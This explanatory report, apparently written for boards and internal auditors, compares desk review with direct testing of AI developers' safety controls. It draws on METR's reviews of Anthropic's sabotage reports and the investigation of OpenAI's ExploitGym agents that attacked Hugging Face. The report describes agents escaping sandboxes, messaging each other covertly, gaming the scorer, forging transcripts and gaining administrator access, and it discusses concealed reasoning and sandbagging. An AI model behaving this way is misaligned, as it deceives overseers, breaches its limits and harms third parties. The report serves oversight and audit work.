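|---|---|---|
| Who | Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, for the Alignment Stress-Testing Team | A small group of METR staff |
| Material | The same information as the report's authors | The unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy |
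| Work | Checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results | Questioned Anthropic in writing and in calls, and judged 16 claims separately |
| Verdict | Agreed about the risk, but disputed some of the framing | Agreed about the risk, but raised three significant and nine minor issues |

The internal reviewers came closer to direct testing because they could analyse the results themselves. METR mainly did desk review. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of transcripts of misbehaving agents, but after talking to Anthropic's researchers it decided that the behaviours in the transcripts were too different from those the monitors were built to catch.

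### Written answers in place of inspection

METR knew that its verdict would depend on facts about training that it could not see. It therefore listed its assumptions and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the list, which it calls an assurance checklist, but not Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish. Among the assumptions were these:

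- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests at any point in its training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this.
- Trainers had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning.
- Anthropic was not withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities.

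An internal auditor could check the third assumption by reading the code that scored the model during training. METR relied on the written answer, but took two precautions in case it was false. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact the volunteers and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not substantially contradict the checklist. One interview is very little corroboration for a checklist that covers training, testing and the model's internal workings.

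The checklist was most useful where Anthropic's first answer was wrong. Anthropic initially indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down but still act on them. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would then miss those intentions.

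METR asked for details. Anthropic investigated, found that the training pressure on the model's reasoning might not have been negligible after all, and revised parts of the report. In the final text, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that its training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and says it has moved away from such training in newer models. Bowman and colleagues say their work with both review teams supported changes to how the company trains models.

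This is good evidence that desk review is useful, because METR got an important claim corrected by asking a follow-up question, without seeing any training code. But METR depended on Anthropic's staff to investigate and report an embarrassing answer. If the staff had repeated that the pressure was negligible, METR would have had little evidence to contradict them.

### What METR disputed, and what it couldn't verify

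METR's most serious objection was to the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic argued that a deceptive model would need to plan its deception in writing, where somebody would notice. METR replied that keeping quiet about bad goals might not need a plan, because training could make it a habit. The model might also recognise a test without writing about it, in which case Anthropic's alignment tests would be weaker evidence than the company claimed.

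METR also noticed that Anthropic had argued that some kinds of sabotage were too complex for Opus 4 without explaining how it judged their complexity. METR pointed out that tampering with safety research or training data might be quite easy if the company took no precautions.

METR also objected to some of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic took the fact that users could easily trick Opus 4 as a sign that it couldn't carry out complicated plans, but METR considered the two largely unrelated. Anthropic also doubted that a misaligned model would pretend to be weak, since people would then use it less. METR answered that the model might be waiting for a better opportunity. METR could raise all these points by reading the text, without running the model.

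An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's improvements to its report, which strengthened the argument but didn't necessarily make the model safer. Anthropic said its edits after August 20 focused on clarifying the existing situation, not on adding safeguards. A board that sees the number of objections fall should ask whether the company changed its safeguards or only its description of them.

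METR said it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. (Effective computing counts better training methods as well as more hardware.) These estimates supported Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 was too similar to its predecessors to be a dangerous surprise. Anthropic also told METR that no employee had reported a breach of its policy related to sabotage, which METR reported as Anthropic's statement. Where Anthropic said it had found no concerning incidents, METR recommended that it do more to collect and document incidents and show them to reviewers.

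Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could check METR's review before publication, but it made no changes. METR later ran a pilot assessment of several companies, none of which could veto the industry-wide report. Even so, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Reviews in 2026

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, about two weeks before the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk was very low but not negligible, though METR thought several supporting claims were weak. METR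 was unsure whether Opus 4.6 was too limited to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR found that Anthropic had left an assumption out of this report. Anthropic's conclusion about the danger of Claude sabotaging research at other AI companies depended on no other major developer using Claude on a large scale. If one did, and had weaker safeguards, the risk would be higher. METR also objected that the main evidence for limits on the model's autonomy was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, who might not notice a new ability as it emerged.

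Anthropic also told METR in private correspondence that its automated scan for training tasks that rewarded the model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had done a basic review of those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious task unnoticed while doing ordinary work. These problems had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable at this, and so more dangerous, than it was, but they left METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other experiments.

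METR would also have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A board that reviews a model before launch won't have this kind of evidence from outside the report.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, on the danger of models automating AI research. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version separately. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) reused some of the earlier evidence, including the answers to the two dozen questions. METR promised a further update if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinion. Reusing answers saves time, but the auditor should ask whether they are still true.

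Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time, and must approve the reviewer. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they keep its secrets.

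Reviewers receive a report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic will ask them to comment within 30 days. They must say whether the information is sufficient and the reasoning sound, where they disagree, how to reduce the risks, and whether the public redactions are reasonable. The policy doesn't entitle them to inspect logs or run tests. Anthropic only expects to "invest some time in answering follow-up questions". In 2025, METR published its review about ten weeks after receiving the draft, and the follow-up question about training pressure was the most productive part of the process. Reviewers with 30 days will have less time for such questions.

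Risk reports are still the only source on some subjects. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses results for Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic has not released. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outsiders can't test Model 2 because they don't have access to it, and without Anthropic's report they might not know it exists.

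### Faults that stay out of the report

A developer can omit an incident from its risk report, as in the earlier example, where the incident register listed only 60 of 100 unauthorised runs. Reviewers may ask whether the register is complete, but the person who answers may know only what is in it.

Errors in raw data are equally hard to find. METR learned about the faulty sabotage test because Anthropic told it. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed the fault, METR would have had only the published scores, and it is hard to tell from a score alone whether it is wrong.

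A reviewer can sometimes detect selective testing because a missing type of test may be obvious. METR noticed that Anthropic had reported no results for Opus 4 with very expensive set-ups, such as running a task 1,000 times and choosing the most common answer. METR thought the model might manage hour-long software tasks with such a set-up, although Anthropic described it as unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes. But if a team runs five versions of a test and reports only the best result, the report will look the same as if the team had run the test once.

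### California's allegations against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a technical report and a separate independent report that it had commissioned. Readers could learn a good deal about this one attack from the two reports.

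On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. Bonta's office also claims that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it ran these tests under strict controls and constant oversight.

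OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He said OpenAI had notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. His quoted statements neither confirm nor dispute the figure of 80. No court has tested the allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes.

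The figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. Press accounts of the suit don't define a loss of control, which could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden website to an attack lasting days. Bonta is seeking financial penalties, so he has a reason to count incidents broadly. OpenAI may also have had good reasons not to publish some incidents, for instance because they were trivial or the details would help attackers.

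If OpenAI did supply the figure, somebody at the company had counted the incidents. An internal auditor who read the same records could have told the board about every incident in that count, including those the public didn't know about. But the count could be too low, because an unmonitored agent could have escaped without anyone recording it. KPBS reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

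The state further alleges that some agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If so, auditors would also have to check whether those agents could have altered the logs.

The state says in its complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas in Bonta's investigation with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to a CyberScoop report quoted by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI says it cooperated, which conflicts with this account. If the state is right, even investigators with the legal power to demand documents learned mostly what the company chose to show them.

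### How much should a clean review reassure a board?

A board can estimate this with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before any check, that a control is failing. A sound control passes a desk review 95% of the time, and a direct test equally often. A failing control passes the desk review 80% of the time, because its paperwork usually looks fine, but passes the direct test only 20% of the time.

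Among 1,000 such controls, 200 are failing and 800 are sound. The checks would then turn out as follows:

| Check | Failing controls that pass | Sound controls that pass | Chance that a control is failing if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | 160 | 760 | 160 ÷ 920 ≈ 17% |
| Direct test | 40 | 760 | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A clean desk review lowers the chance that the control is failing from 20% to about 17%, so the directors learn little from it. A clean test lowers the chance to 5%. In general, the chance that a control that passes is actually failing is *pf* ÷ (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*s*), where *p* is the chance of failure before the check, *f* is the share of failing controls that pass and *s* is the share of sound controls that pass.

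A bad result from a desk review is much more informative than a good one. The reviewers would object to 40 of the faulty controls and 40 of the sound ones, so a control that fails desk review has a 50% chance of being faulty, compared with 80% for one that fails the direct test.

A second clean desk review adds little. Even if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, two clean reviews lower the chance of failure only to about 15%, and it would take nine clean reviews to match one clean test. In practice, reviewers are rarely independent. For example, METR read a draft of the internal review while assessing the 2025 sabotage report, and both teams relied on much of the same evidence.

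Selective reporting can make a direct test almost as uninformative as a desk review. If a failing control has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent versions of the test, it will pass at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). A sound control will almost always pass at least one. If the team reports only the best result, a board that doesn't know about the other four would put the chance that the control is failing at about 5%, when it should be about 14%.

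All of these conclusions depend on invented inputs. Nobody has measured how often safety controls at AI developers are failing, or how often sound and failing controls pass a desk review or a direct test. The assumed share of failing controls has a large effect on the results. If half of all controls were failing, there would be a 46% chance that a control was failing after a clean desk review, and a 17% chance after a clean direct test.

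Experiments on models offer some clues about direct testing, though they don't measure how well auditors test a company's controls. The AI auditor in *AuditBench* missed hidden behaviours 42% of the time with its best tool. If direct tests missed failures that often, instead of the assumed 20% of the time, a clean test would lower the chance of failure only to about 10%. In the sandbagging game, the auditors wrongly accused all three honest models in the first phase, so the assumption that sound controls pass 95% of the time may also be too generous.

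A developer could measure some of these rates by planting faults. For desk review, it could insert known errors into a practice risk report and count how many the reviewers find. For direct testing, Anthropic has trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, to learn whether its alignment audits would expose them. Three models are too few to estimate the miss rate well, because auditors who miss 63% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

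## What have outside examiners found when working inside a developer?

The fullest public record of outsiders examining a developer's internal evidence dates from the summer of 2026. OpenAI let three outside researchers study its agents' attack on Hugging Face while its own staff were still investigating, and the two groups published separate reports on August 26. The researchers' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

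The attack grew out of a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI gave each agent a program with a known security flaw, and the agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, or closed environments, with no approved way to communicate. But they all installed software from the same internal server, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They used the messages to look for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face.

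### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the attack and the conditions of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On July 29, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

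The outside examiners were studying how the agents behaved. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. An internal auditor would normally start with those subjects because they concern the company's controls.

OpenAI planned a stay of two days. It later invited the investigators back twice, after they had pointed out gaps in the evidence.

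| Stay | Records available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more. The full message board arrived late on the last day | Too little to be confident |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with more time to study the message board | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | They had most of the relevant activity, and agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

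The investigators examined raw records first-hand, so this was direct testing. However, they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask its staff to extract the data they wanted. They also could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

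Over six days, the outside examiners spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and learned how OpenAI had assembled the data. Several researchers also mentioned that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period the examiners had agreed to study.

### Finding out what was missing

OpenAI chose the first transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a sensible way to find the worst behaviour quickly, but it left the investigators unsure how much other bad behaviour there was.

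To check, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board, and 15 of these concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They then searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, and found only three. Because the sample was so small, the true share of agents in the transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. Even at 48%, most of the attack would be missing.

OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It put the share at roughly 30% after allowing for some that its search had missed. It then supplied every ExploitGym transcript in which an agent had accessed the main message board during the period. The investigators used this larger set to repeat their test on 100 new messages chosen at random. They found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages and identified the likely agent for six more. With only one message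 unexplained, the result is just enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, that agents outside the set wrote 5% or more of the messages.

This is the completeness test an auditor would use on an incident register. It worked because the message board and the transcripts came from different systems.

Many transcripts were missing short stretches, so the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the message-board activity. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. The investigators saw no successful attempt to delete or alter messages, but they had no transcripts from July 19 and could not rule one out.

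### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the three investigators could not read them all in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from the company. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked selected passages by hand but admit they often had to defer to the agents.

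Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader look at the case, and it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

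GPT-5.6 Sol also produced about 5% of the activity under investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader accepts that this method may be fine today but warns that it would fail catastrophically if models were really scheming together. Others ask whether the team could have used another company's model or an open-weight one.

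That would have been a useful precaution, but the investigators would still have had too much material to read. They ran 12 separate searches across the whole set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, and had no time to read much of the output from several of them. They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' mistakes, but that the investigation could not have been done in six days without AI.

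### What the outsiders found

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. One agent divided the cheating into projects and assigned tasks to hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the rest.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret text for any task. They did not just submit it, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would check how they got the answer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by cheating. An auditor would want to report this flaw in the scoring separately from the attack, since OpenAI uses such scores to decide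 which safeguards a model needs.

Believing that somebody would read their transcripts also led agents to tamper with them. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain such false entries. All the false entries that the investigators noticed were small, obvious trials. More skilful forgeries would be harder to spot, so the true number may be higher.

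The investigators learned of these successful forgeries only on their third visit. Their earlier search for deception had missed them, and the search they then designed to find tampering also missed at least one known case. If OpenAI had published after the first two days, as originally planned, neither the investigators nor their readers would have known that some of the evidence was false.

The agents seemed much more focused on fooling the scoring program than on fooling people. A search for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

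### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers a much longer period, from April 20, when an agent first wrote a file to the shared server, through the company's response in late July. The outside examiners did not see it before publication, and their agreement did not allow them to check the report's claims. OpenAI had read the examiners' drafts, so the two accounts are not fully independent where they agree.

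| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find working Hugging Face credentials | About 09:40 on July 10; two credentials | 09:41 on July 10; 14 credentials |
| Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | About 16:00 on July 11 | 16:07 on July 11 |
| Main motive for the attack | To learn how the scoring program worked | To find solutions to the tasks |
| Tampering with transcripts | False entries in at least 96 | No observed effect on the logs that graders or monitors see |
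| Impossible tasks | 30–40%, as estimated by ExploitGym's creators | No model has ever solved 198 of 898 (22%) |

The times match closely, which is reassuring because the outside examiners had to estimate theirs. Their transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so they worked from the points where a clock time happened to appear. They then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions and found their estimates accurate to within a few minutes.

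The disagreement about motive affects what OpenAI should repair. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to copy answers, as OpenAI says, keeping answers off the internet would remove much of the temptation. If they wanted to understand the scoring program, as the outsiders say, they might attack any system that seemed likely to contain clues about it. The outsiders' explanation has more published evidence. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter post with the same title as the full report, says that learning about the scoring program was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Looking for solutions to particular tasks was another, so OpenAI's explanation has some support but is incomplete.

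The two accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI may mean that no agent managed to rewrite a log afterward, and the outsiders found no successful case of that either. But the transcripts with false entries came from OpenAI, and anyone reading them would have seen the wrong output. A board that received both reports should ask which log the company's monitors read and have someone check it for the 96 known forgeries.

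OpenAI also gives many details about its own mistakes. On June 27, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, heavy use by the agents crashed the server, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on July 7, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

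OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. None of this is in the outsiders' main findings, because they had agreed not to assess safeguards. They mention the crash and the rebuilding of the server only as background to the agents' behaviour.

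The outsiders tested the records from July 7 onwards, but for June 26 to July 6 they saw only one transcript and relied on OpenAI's written statement that they were missing no critical steps related to the incident. According to OpenAI's own timeline, agents were running commands on the shared server during those earlier days, which also included the June 27 alert. OpenAI may have judged that these events belonged to a separate breach, since the later attack used different vulnerabilities, but somebody studying how the attack became possible would have wanted to see them.

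### Questions that neither report settles

METR's July 29 agreement with OpenAI left out three questions METR had wanted to ask: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. On July 28, METR had published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, what access they would need and how they should share their findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and examine the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers running or at least reviewing the investigations.

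OpenAI found that agents had received rewards in training for finding unintended shortcuts, and that this kind of cheating became more common as training went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI also found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one training run. These findings are plausible and unflattering to the company, which is a reason to believe them, but no outsider has checked them.

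OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but OpenAI improved its detection with this attack in mind. To find out whether the monitoring would catch a different attack, a tester would need to use examples its designers had not seen and count false alarms. METR and Redwood staff tested OpenAI's monitoring that summer and found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed.

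Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The outside examiners suspect that some external process ended the agents' runs, but they do not know what it was. An employee with access to the job scheduling system might be able to find out quickly.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report except the broad terms of their agreement. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the public version, and they had to paraphrase others. It also cut details about how the main model had been trained. In return, the investigators could publish a statement about the redactions. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important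 to their conclusions.

One LessWrong commenter argues that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite these or any other investigators next time. The commenter thinks the investigators did good work under bad terms, and wants outside investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Another commenter replies that the report, despite its limits, is much better than having only the company's own version.

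The published text contains findings that embarrass OpenAI, including false transcripts that fit badly with its own account, so the company did not use its power to remove everything awkward. But the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They say this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

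Money was a smaller problem for METR, which says it accepts no compensation for this kind of work, though developers have given it access and computing credits. OpenAI says it also worked with CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate its understanding of the incident. According to the technical report, CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. A company can reasonably hire such help, but this work does not count as a second independent investigation.

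### From six days to four months

Embedded assessors have much more time than the August investigators did. The table compares the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic, including an earlier test of Anthropic's monitoring listed in METR's publications.

| Arrangement | People and time | What the outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Three people, six days | Transcripts and messages extracted by OpenAI, and staff on request |
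| Test of Anthropic's monitoring, published in March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor and secure internal agents |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Code, documentation and some technical staff |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Saved copies of models from training, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour |
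| METR at Anthropic, from late 2026 | Six people | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams |

One METR employee tested Anthropic's monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. This suggests that a small internal team could learn a lot from the same exercise if someone on it had the right skills.

Apollo's access could help answer the question the August investigators had to leave out. It can use saved copies of a model from different stages of training to test when a bad habit first appeared and whether later training made it worse. It can also run new experiments, while the August team had only records of a model that OpenAI had locked away. But the four propositions Apollo is examining do not cover whether staff respond properly to an alert, and failure to do so was one of the main problems before the Hugging Face attack.

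That failure also strengthens Sydney Von Arx's criticism that OpenAI's embedded assessors have too little access to staff and internal messages. In August, staff told the investigators about the earlier message boards, which were outside the records they had come to study. The reasons for the June 27 decision to let the test continue are more likely to be in messages between the people on call than in any model's transcript.

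OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, but this helps only assessors who already know whom to ask for. Letting assessors search the messages about a particular incident, with personal and legal material removed, would be more useful. A search limited to one incident also carries less risk of leaks and self-censorship than a search of the whole company's messages.

In a post of October 6, METR argues that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. So an auditor would need to test who can alter a log, including which agents can, before relying on it.

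### What an internal auditor could do better

The outside examiners needed three invitations and lost days drafting reports about incomplete data and waiting for the rest. An internal auditor with a broad mandate could have searched the infrastructure directly, drawn their own sample on the first day and seen immediately that 285 transcripts were too few. The auditor could also have traced the incident back to May and forward to July 19, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

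The auditor should use much of that advantage to examine the response to the early warnings. He would ask who received the alert on June 27, what they knew about the message board, who had the authority to stop the test, and why the information did not reach the leaders responsible. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate such cases and who may pause a test. The auditor can check these promises with a drill in which a harmless test agent leaves a message where it should not, and he times how long it takes someone to stop the run.

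Developers need to protect evidence early. OpenAI had good reason to shut down the model that led the attack, and it kept copies in restricted storage. An auditor could ask in advance for a procedure that allows supervised experiments on such a copy in an isolated environment. Without one, the company has to choose between containing a dangerous model and learning why it behaved as it did. The procedure should also require staff to copy the logs before they rebuild a server.

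An employee who audits the response will have colleagues among the people he criticises, and may own shares whose value depends on the outcome. The August investigators had neither problem but still felt some pressure to keep the company willing to cooperate. An internal auditor has the advantage of reporting to the board, so managers don't need to remove trade secrets from his report. The board can protect this advantage by receiving his first draft when management does, along with a list of every change managers later request. It could also ask an outsider to repeat one of his tests on records the outsider chooses.

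## How do self-reports compare with inspections in other industries?

There are only a few cases at AI developers where a report can be compared with a first-hand check of the same events. Environmental and bank regulators have many more because they supervise hundreds of similar factories and banks. Nuclear inspectors have one famous failure to learn from.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons to sample the waste water and chimney gases. The rules are strict on paper. Audit teams must have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in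 a row, and auditors can lose their certification for filing an inaccurate report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different set of rules with the regulator's help. Their two-year trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose about half at random for the new rules, which made four changes:

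- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900 at the time.
- Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

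Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors there did not know that anyone might repeat their readings.

The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old rules reported that only 7% of plants exceeded it, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their dust readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a figure shows compliance without looking suspiciously low. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

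The table includes all the air and water pollutants that the researchers compared.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Smallest possible share of the auditor's "within the limit" readings that were false | 34% | 8% |

The last row follows from the other two. Under the old rules, auditors passed 85 of every 100 readings when only 56 were within the limit, so at least 29 of the 85 passes were false. That means auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that were really over the limit, compared with at least 14% under the new rules. These rates come from real audits, unlike the invented ones used earlier to show how much a clean review should reassure a board. But they compare badly motivated auditors with better motivated ones, not desk review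 with direct testing.

The auditors under the old rules worked on-site, but their reports were still unreliable. Factories paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that a full audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably visited but skipped some of the samples and made up the missing readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied, so dishonest individuals were not the main problem. Reported pollution at those factories also jumped when bonuses for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the trial did not test the four changes separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checks can simply keep the money.

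More accurate reports also reduced pollution, but mainly at factories where the regulator was likely to act on them. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator rarely cut off power to factories slightly over the limit, but it often did so when readings were more than ten times the limit.

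Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the improvement might fade over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### What an AI developer could copy

A board could adopt much of this arrangement for its internal auditors. The head of a safety team should have no say in which auditor examines her evaluations, and the chief audit executive could have a second person repeat one test in five without warning. The auditors also need enough time. Like a Gujarat auditor on half pay, an auditor given 20 days for an 80-day job lacks the resources to do it properly.

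Paying for accuracy is harder for AI developers to adopt, because it requires an agreed way to measure the right answer. Two technicians with the same equipment can expect similar readings of the dust in one chimney, but two competent evaluators may design different tests of whether a model deceives people and reach different conclusions. An evaluator whose bonus depended on matching another's results would have a reason to copy the other's methods, including any mistakes. A developer could still reward accuracy on narrower facts, such as how many agent sessions the monitor missed or how many people can copy a model's weights.

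AI models are easier to check than factories in one respect, because a saved copy of a model stays the same and a second tester can examine exactly what the first one examined. A factory's emissions may change in the ten days between an audit and a back-check. However, the model may recognise the test. Factory operators had a similar advantage in ordinary audits, because they knew the dates and could run their pollution filters on those days, but the back-checks were unannounced.

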